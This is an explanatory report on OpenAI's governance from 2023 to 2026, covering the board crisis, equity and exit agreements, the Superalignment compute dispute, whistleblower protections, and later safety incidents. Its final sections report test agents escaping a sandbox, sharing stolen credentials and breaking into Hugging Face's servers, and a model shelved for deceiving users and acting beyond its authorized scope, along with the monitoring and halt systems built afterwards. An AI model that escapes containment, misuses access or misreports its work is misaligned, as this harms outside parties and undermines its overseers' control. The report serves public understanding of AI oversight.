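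Microsoft's offer weakened the board's position even if the directors were willing to let OpenAI collapse. Without the offer, a collapse might have scattered the staff and slowed their work, but now most of them could continue it under Altman at Microsoft, which had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and no nonprofit board above it. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the mission, according to California Insider.

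The offer also made the staff's threat credible, because they could leave without each having to find a new job. Their departure would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no employees, and they had stated their conditions for staying in their letter. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Taylor and Summers joined him on a new board. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

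### What the tender offer meant to an employee

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The offer would value the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put the share sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

Suppose an engineer has vested equity equal to 0.005% of the company. At a company valuation of $86 billion, her equity is worth $4.3 million. If the offer lets her sell half, she receives $2.15 million in cash before tax. The table compares what she might have expected from four outcomes.

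| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Value of what she still holds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $2.15 million | $2.15 million |
| The sale is cancelled and OpenAI's value falls to $29 billion | $0 | $1.45 million |
| Most staff leave and her equity becomes worthless | $0 | $0 |
| She joins Microsoft, which replaces her equity in full | $0 | $4.3 million |

Only the $86 billion valuation comes from reports of the planned sale. The size of her holding, the half she may sell and the values after a crisis are assumptions. The example also assumes that equity changes in proportion to the company's value. Microsoft might have paid her over several years or attached other conditions. But the assumed holding is reasonable. Nadella's figure of nearly $25 billion averages about $32 million across 770 employees, although founders and early staff probably account for much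 of that.

Under these assumptions, the engineer's best outcome is Altman's return, because it is the only one that soon gets her cash. This gives her a reason to sign even if she has no opinion of him as a manager. She might have accepted a different chief executive if the board had persuaded her that the investors would still buy. The directors offered no such assurance, and by Monday they had named two interim chief executives in three days.

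### Why the staff signed

Almost everyone at OpenAI had a financial reason to want the crisis over. Toner mentioned the tender offer when she explained the letter, but she also said that people loved their teams, cared about their work and feared retaliation from Altman. Employees had little reason to admit to a financial motive, so its absence from their public statements is weak evidence that they didn't have one. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend, but his testimony should also be treated with some caution because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

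Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the jury a different reason for supporting Altman's return. She feared that without him the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be less devoted to safety. Her choice shows how the dispute divided people who shared the directors' concerns, since someone could distrust Altman and still prefer that he work at OpenAI, under a nonprofit board, than at Microsoft without one.

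Many employees trusted Altman. Hundreds posted messages of support that weekend, and many repeated the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But signing the employees' letter to the board is poor evidence of trust, because two of the people who had complained most about Altman's honesty also signed it. In the letter, employees criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and the board's decision to replace Murati. They could sign it without knowing whether Altman had been honest with the directors, who had not given staff enough information to judge.

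Even Sutskever, who was on the losing side, called the board's handling of the dismissal rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Nadella, whose company had a large investment to protect, called it "amateur city". It might have helped if the directors had secured Murati's public support, spoken to the people named in the memo and prepared a statement with examples. But each step would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan, and Sutskever believed Altman would then have stopped it. The directors chose surprise, so they had to win over the staff and Microsoft after the announcement, and they tried to do so without explaining their decision.

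The board's silence seems to best explain why it lost the staff's support, and Microsoft's offer to hire them seems to best explain why the board could not wait for tempers to cool. The tender offer probably led more employees to sign the letter, and to sign it sooner. It is harder to believe that the tender offer alone decided the outcome, since employees with a purely financial motive would have favoured any settlement that saved the sale.

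### What the board and its safety committee can do now

Altman and Microsoft both had some influence over who would supervise Altman. In a November 2023 text thread, he discussed possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his advice. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

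The new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but OpenAI's exit agreements still barred departing staff from criticising the company. In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. That September it removed him from the committee and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. The reorganised committee could delay a release over safety concerns until OpenAI had dealt with them.

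In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent, according to The Next Web. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to accept the restructuring because both supervise charities. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

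Under these terms, the Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, even though it owns only about a quarter of the shares. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own criteria. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

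In 2023, the directors removed the chief executive and put the whole company's future in doubt. The committee's power to halt a release lets directors stop a particular model without doing either. The attorneys general, who are outside the company, can also insist that it keep to the terms.

However, the Foundation and the corporation were not very independent of each other when the restructuring took effect. Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The Foundation could replace the corporation's directors if they refused to dismiss a chief executive, but most of the people voting to do so would be voting to remove themselves. The committee still learns about a model mainly from the executives and staff who built it. The agreements do not stop those staff from threatening to leave if the committee blocks a release that their equity depends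 on.

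## Computing power, equity and exit agreements at OpenAI, 2023–2024

Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, and he formally left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, had led a safety team called Superalignment. Only leadership could grant the computing power the team needed, and without Sutskever the team had nobody senior enough to secure it. Leike resigned in protest the week Sutskever left, and OpenAI broke up the team. That same week, Vox revealed the contracts that kept former employees from criticising the company.

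### A promise of 20 percent

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a very large scale. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods could detect them. All of this takes a lot of computing power, or compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

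The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years. The team might get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent a year with most of it in the fourth.

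Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and that its total doubled every year after that. The table shows the team's share of that total under three ways of keeping the promise.

| Year | Company's total | Team gets 20 units every year | Team gets 5 units every year | Team gets 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
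| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Even if the team got 20 units every year, it would end up with a fortieth of the company's computing power. If OpenAI delayed most of the 20 percent until the fourth year, nobody could show before 2027 that it had broken its promise.

It was also unclear who the computing power was for. Near the top of the announcement, just after introducing the new team, OpenAI dedicated it to "this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicated it to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute.

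### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got far less through the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but leadership routinely turned this team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

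The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had stopped the team's more ambitious projects.

Five sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. That would be consistent with leadership no longer trusting Sutskever or no longer having to listen to him. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, in which case the refusals were probably not revenge. Neglect is also hard to distinguish from a general shortage without knowing how often leadership refused other teams. But the sources agree that leadership refused the team computing power, and OpenAI has published no figures to contradict them.

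Leike gave his reasons on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to him and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose. They wanted more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones.

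Altman and Brockman's reply reflects a real disagreement about how to do safety research. Someone who thinks the dangers of superintelligence are best studied in today's models could reasonably move chips from Superalignment to testing. But OpenAI had publicly promised computing power for the longer-term problem, and they did not say whether it had kept that promise. Later that summer Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. That description fits the line about many teams contributing, but it could also cover routine pre-launch product testing, which the 2023 announcement had described as separate from the new team's work.

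OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was moving them to other groups, and it did not restore the team. At least six other safety researchers had left in recent months, Kahn reported, and OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

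If OpenAI had made a clearer promise, such as a set number of chips per quarter, safety staff could have taken any shortfall to the board, and directors could have checked the figure. Instead, they had to request computing power one project at a time from people who also had to supply the product teams.

### What departing employees had to sign

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. OpenAI sent employees who resigned a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against the company and agreed not to criticise it. Willison quoted Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, as writing that the agreement forbade criticism for life and that even acknowledging its existence was a breach.

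Companies often ask for such a release but usually pay extra severance in return. OpenAI instead offered departing employees the shares they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, the company's term for its share-like equity, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to have the papers checked, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

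One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, that anyone who did not sign would be shut out of future tender offers. He would have kept his shares but had no practical way to sell them, since OpenAI also restricts private transfers, as Allocations, an investment firm, notes. OpenAI could impose this penalty and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

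The founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company" and decide who could take part in a tender offer. OpenAI could also force former employees to sell their units back at fair market value. Staff said they had declared a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities whenever they received units, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), and some wondered whether OpenAI could buy them out for nothing. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

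*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about former staff who might still be bound by their exit agreements, points out that people who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. A safety researcher who signed and later warned the public about a model could therefore lose more than their equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

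Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. Altman said he agreed, but little changed, according to Kokotajlo's account in a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He also refused to sign the exit papers.

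Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million. In an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, he said it made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to another reader that giving it up would leave the other 15 percent. The family's total would then have been about $2 million, and he expected to be left with $300,000. TIME put the equity alone at about $2 million, which would leave about $350,000 if the 85 percent is right.

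He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He also doubted whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Refusing the exit papers left him free to say that he distrusted OpenAI's leadership, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still prevented him from publishing the internal documents that might have persuaded others.

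Kokotajlo appears to have lost none of his vested equity, though he had been prepared to lose it when he refused to sign the exit agreement. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. He could not have known that OpenAI would back down, so the $300,000 he expected to have left is the better measure of how brave his refusal was.

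His case is a poor guide to what most safety staff would do. The post on non-disparagement estimates that most departing employees signed, since refusing could cost them millions. The agreement also barred signers from disclosing that they had signed, so until someone refused, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because of the agreement.

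### How OpenAI backed down

Vox published the terms on Friday 17 May, and Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had been "genuinely embarrassed" to learn of the provision. Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed a separation letter that spelled out the threat to vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023.

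Executives sign long documents they haven't read, so Altman's signature does not prove he knew about the clauses. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because the separation letter stated the threat in one plain sentence and company representatives were pressing people to sign that same spring. If leadership did not know about the clauses, it had let its staff threaten employees' savings for about five years without checking the documents they sent out.

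Employees reacted angrily. One who resigned in early June tagged Altman in a company-wide Slack channel and wrote that his trust in the leadership "has been completely broken". He asked how Altman could expect people to trust him with powerful AI after failing at something much more basic.

On 23 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and release former employees from existing ones, CNBC reported. The exception was mutual clauses, in which the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered "a majority" of past employees, which leaves an unknown number still bound. Senior staff would be more likely to have a mutual clause, because they are more likely to negotiate their own exit terms.

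The promise not to cancel equity did not help people who could not sell it. In late May, one former employee wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would ever exclude anyone from a tender offer, and said that he and others could not "feel safe from retaliation" until they knew. OpenAI changed its stock sale rules in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

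| Subject | Earlier tender offers | Rules announced in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could sell | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff, in at least two offers | The same limit for both |
| Former staff working for competitors | Excluded from the offer, but could sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced sale to the company | Allowed at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI promised not to enforce it and to revise the documents |

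The old limits on share sales affected even former employees who had signed all their exit agreements. A former employee with $6 million of vested shares would have needed three tender offers to sell them, and OpenAI hoped to hold about one a year. A current employee could have sold them all in one offer. OpenAI had defended treating competitors' staff separately by saying that the law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information, including confidential financial data. This concern was legitimate, but the company evidently found a way around it. Fortune (2024) noted in December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still held.

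OpenAI kept one advantage for current staff. If people want to sell more shares than investors have agreed to buy, current staff go first.

OpenAI conceded on the exit papers within a week and on most of the tender rules within about five weeks, but in ten months it had conceded very little to the Superalignment team over computing power. This was probably because the equity problem affected more people. The shortage of computing power hurt about 25 people, while every OpenAI employee with equity would one day be a former employee. The threat to equity also made it harder to recruit from competitors. The exit papers were also in writing, so leadership could not argue about what they meant.

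### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was one of its organisers. William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. Sutskever and Leike did not sign.

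"Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," the signatories wrote, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A company learns from its own test that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, but releases it with weak safeguards and misdescribes the test in public. The company might have broken some law, but an employee who reported it to a government agency could not be sure of that, and might have no legal remedy if the company fired her.

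The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles. One was not to use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. OpenAI had already conceded most of that principle. The main argument against a complete ban is that some departing employees would rather be paid to stay silent, and that a mutual non-disparagement clause also protects the employee's reputation. But silence about a danger to the public harms people who had no part in the agreement.

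The signatories also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline run by the company does not reach regulators or an outside body. Detailed reports also tend to identify the people who wrote them. If eight people have seen a test result, leadership can work out fairly quickly who reported it. A vague report protects the writer better but is easier to dismiss, and a board that cannot question the writer will struggle to tell a serious warning from a mistake or a grudge. An outside intermediary who knows the writer's name could help by passing questions and answers between the writer and the board.

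Another principle called for "a culture of open criticism", in which current and former staff could raise concerns about risks with the public, the board and regulators, provided that they protected trade secrets. Staff may become less candid with each other if any colleague can repeat their doubts in public. A researcher who expects to see her half-finished analysis in a newspaper might not write it down, and then the company's safety committee would never see it. The proviso also leaves open who decides what counts as a trade secret. If the company does, it could label almost any test result secret.

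The most contentious principle asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They argued that until then, staff should remain free to go to the public.

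A company has good reason to resist this principle. A trade secret is valuable only while competitors don't know it, and publication is irreversible. An employee could decide on her own that the internal process had failed, perhaps because the board had heard her out and disagreed. Someone with a grievance could claim to be warning the public while handing a competitor the company's methods. Some information is also dangerous in itself, such as the exact prompts that get a model to help with a weapon.

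Some warnings can be made without revealing trade secrets. For example, a researcher might reveal that a model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 40 out of 100 tests, and that leadership had seen the result before approving the release. Competitors would learn something about the model's abilities but nothing about how to build it. If she also published the training code, she would give away valuable property without making the warning much stronger. A rule could protect disclosure of the result and the decision while leaving the company free to act against anyone who published the code. Some cases would still be hard, because proving that a result is real sometimes requires details that competitors could use.

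Bullock and Arnold favour a narrower approach. They warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take secrets with impunity. The federal bill they support, one of several proposed after the controversy, protects reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials, but not to the press or watchdog groups. That restriction deals with most of the worry about trade secrets, since officials have less use for them than competitors do, but whistleblowers must then depend on an official who is willing and able to act. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the signatories without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defence" that fails if they cannot speak without retribution.

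OpenAI answered the letter in general terms. Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The signatories also gave few specifics about the dangers they had seen, largely because of their confidentiality agreements. Platformer pointed to this weakness in the title *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

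In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They also said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

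SEC rules forbid impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers' claims about the agreements remain unproven, but if they are accurate, OpenAI could have broken this rule without suing anyone. The complaint is therefore harder to answer than the criticism in the press, because never having enforced the agreements is not a full defence. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

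Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The average per recipient, about $5 million, is nearly three times what Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. However, a few very large awards raise that average, and most people who report get nothing.

The SEC's rules help safety staff only in some cases. A researcher who tells the agency that a model is dangerous has reported a possible violation of securities law only if the company also misled investors, for example by telling them the model had passed a safety test that it had failed.

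### Vesting and share sales in 2026

OpenAI's current staff have far more money at stake than Kokotajlo did. Quartz reports that stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In October that year, more than 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each.

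In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending a vesting restriction on new hires, which Particle News describes as a six-month wait before any equity vested. Under the old rule, a researcher whose $6 million grant vests evenly over four years would keep none of it if she resigned in protest after four months. She would now keep $500,000 but still forfeit $5.5 million, so the change does little to reduce the financial loss from resigning.

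She may also find her $500,000 hard to sell. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the 2025 share sale was open only to current and former staff who had spent at least two years at the company. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, has about $700,000 in shares that he cannot sell until OpenAI has gone public and a lockup, a waiting period for insiders, has ended. "So I'm just stuck," he said (Roytburg, 2026). Ho left to start a business, not to protest about safety. The day after he left, he publicly criticised OpenAI's finances and argued that the leading AI companies were overvalued, though he could lose money if investors agreed with him. Under the exit papers of 2024, he could have lost his shares for this criticism.

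Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI after four months there. The company still had a six-month wait for vesting, so he gave up his equity, though he still held some in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Axios contrasts him with other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

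Vesting schedules probably discourage dissent most among people who have been at a company for a year or two. They have seen enough to judge its leadership, but most of their grant is unvested, and at OpenAI they may not yet qualify for a share sale. Someone who joined a few months ago has less personal history at the company and, like Coxon, may have savings from an earlier job. A long-serving employee who sold $11 million of shares can afford a lawyer and several years without a salary, so high pay makes some dissenters harder to punish once they have the money.

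The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of people who spoke up. Those who kept quiet to protect their equity don't say so, and others may keep quiet because they agree with leadership. OpenAI still decides when to hold a tender offer, how long people must have worked there to take part and how much each may sell. It has promised former staff the same limits as current staff, and there is no public evidence that it has since excluded a critic. If OpenAI went public, it would lose most of this control once the lockup ended, because former employees could sell on the open market without its permission. Going public would not protect current employees' unvested equity.

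## Ignored warnings and a shelved release at OpenAI, 2026

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. By their account, nothing changed. In July, models under test broke into another company's servers. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because the model did badly in safety tests. Both concerns conflicted with a launch date, but leadership acted only on the one about GPT-6.1 Astra.

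### The employees' emails

The employees' account comes from a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The reporters saw emails in which the two described their worries about monitoring. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards. Two employees also told the paper that workers had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that each time the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

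Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. The published parts of his reply do not dispute the exchange. They also don't quite answer the complaint, because these employees had already reached top executives, and a reporting channel doesn't oblige whoever receives a warning to act on it.

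The Times did not publish the full emails, so outsiders cannot tell what monitoring the employees asked for or whether the executives gave any reason besides the schedule. It also did not name the executives who received the emails. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Sam Altman was not closely involved, but this does not show that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails. The claim that no protections followed rests on the employees' word. The Times disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

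Outside security researchers described a similar reception. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another group's report of a serious flaw stalled in the official reporting programme until one of the group's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded quickly. The flaws were unrelated to monitoring models under test, but OpenAI's handling of them lends some support to the employees' complaint that it was slow to act on unwelcome security news.

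### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. Agents are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. These agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to customers, also took part.

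Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They used Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network, as a message board to share tools and passwords. 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

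Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On 10 July one found access credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, eventually reaching 41 of them. By 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories. According to Muncaster's article *OpenAI* (2026), the outside evaluator METR counted 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and more than 700 of those agents joined the attack.

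Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its own network, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, and it made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### The signals OpenAI missed

By its own account, OpenAI had at least three chances to notice the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools found | What OpenAI did |
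|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its August report mentions no attempt to stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious probing of the network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
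| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) was blunter, writing in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" the warnings.

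The June responders knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. Those leaders could have kept the tests switched off. The two employees' warning did reach top executives, who decided not to act on it.

Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blamed the people who let the tests keep "running after the warning signs started flashing". That may be harsh on the on-call staff. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end a test when a model misbehaves, which suggests the rules were unclear in June. Employees who aren't sure they're allowed to stop an expensive test have a strong reason to let it continue.

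OpenAI's later statements support the employees' general complaint. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning, and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI claimed that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

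The employees' request might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI was describing a system it built afterwards, and the employees may have asked for something much more limited. An alert also works only if someone stops the test, and no one did so in response to the 27 June alert. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

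An incident on 20 September tested the new monitoring. A research model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That was far quicker than in June and July, but too slow for a rule built around a 30-minute decision. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, which can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Any longer delay now comes mostly from deciding whether to intervene.

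### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend.

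GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", sometimes continuing a task without asking the user's permission, or using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user.

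The model was also less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. The Hugging Face attack had shown what a persistent agent can do when it ignores its limits.

It is less clear who made the decision. The Times attributed it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained it in public, but neither identified who decided or described an argument with executives. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called it "normal course" on CNBC because the model would not have been good for users. Leadership may have overruled people who wanted to launch, or everyone may have agreed once they saw the results. Safety staff got the outcome their tests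 supported, but there is no public evidence that they had to overcome opposition to get it.

OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and hoped to train later models from the same base as the shelved one. It lost a new product just before its annual developer conference, while Anthropic had a strong competing model. But a deceptive assistant would have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve it. Better monitoring of internal tests, by contrast, would have brought customers no visible benefit, and the people it might have protected, such as Hugging Face's users, had no say in OpenAI's schedule.

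### What had changed by September

In the spring, executives were weighing a definite delay against a harm that had not yet happened. After July, they knew that agents under test could attack a real company. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Leadership had therefore begun to accept slower progress in return for more safety before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

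OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to analyse the agents' behaviour. But it asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three missed signals and the employees' emails all came before that period. The review put much more pressure on OpenAI to explain what its agents had done than on executives to explain how they had treated earlier warnings.

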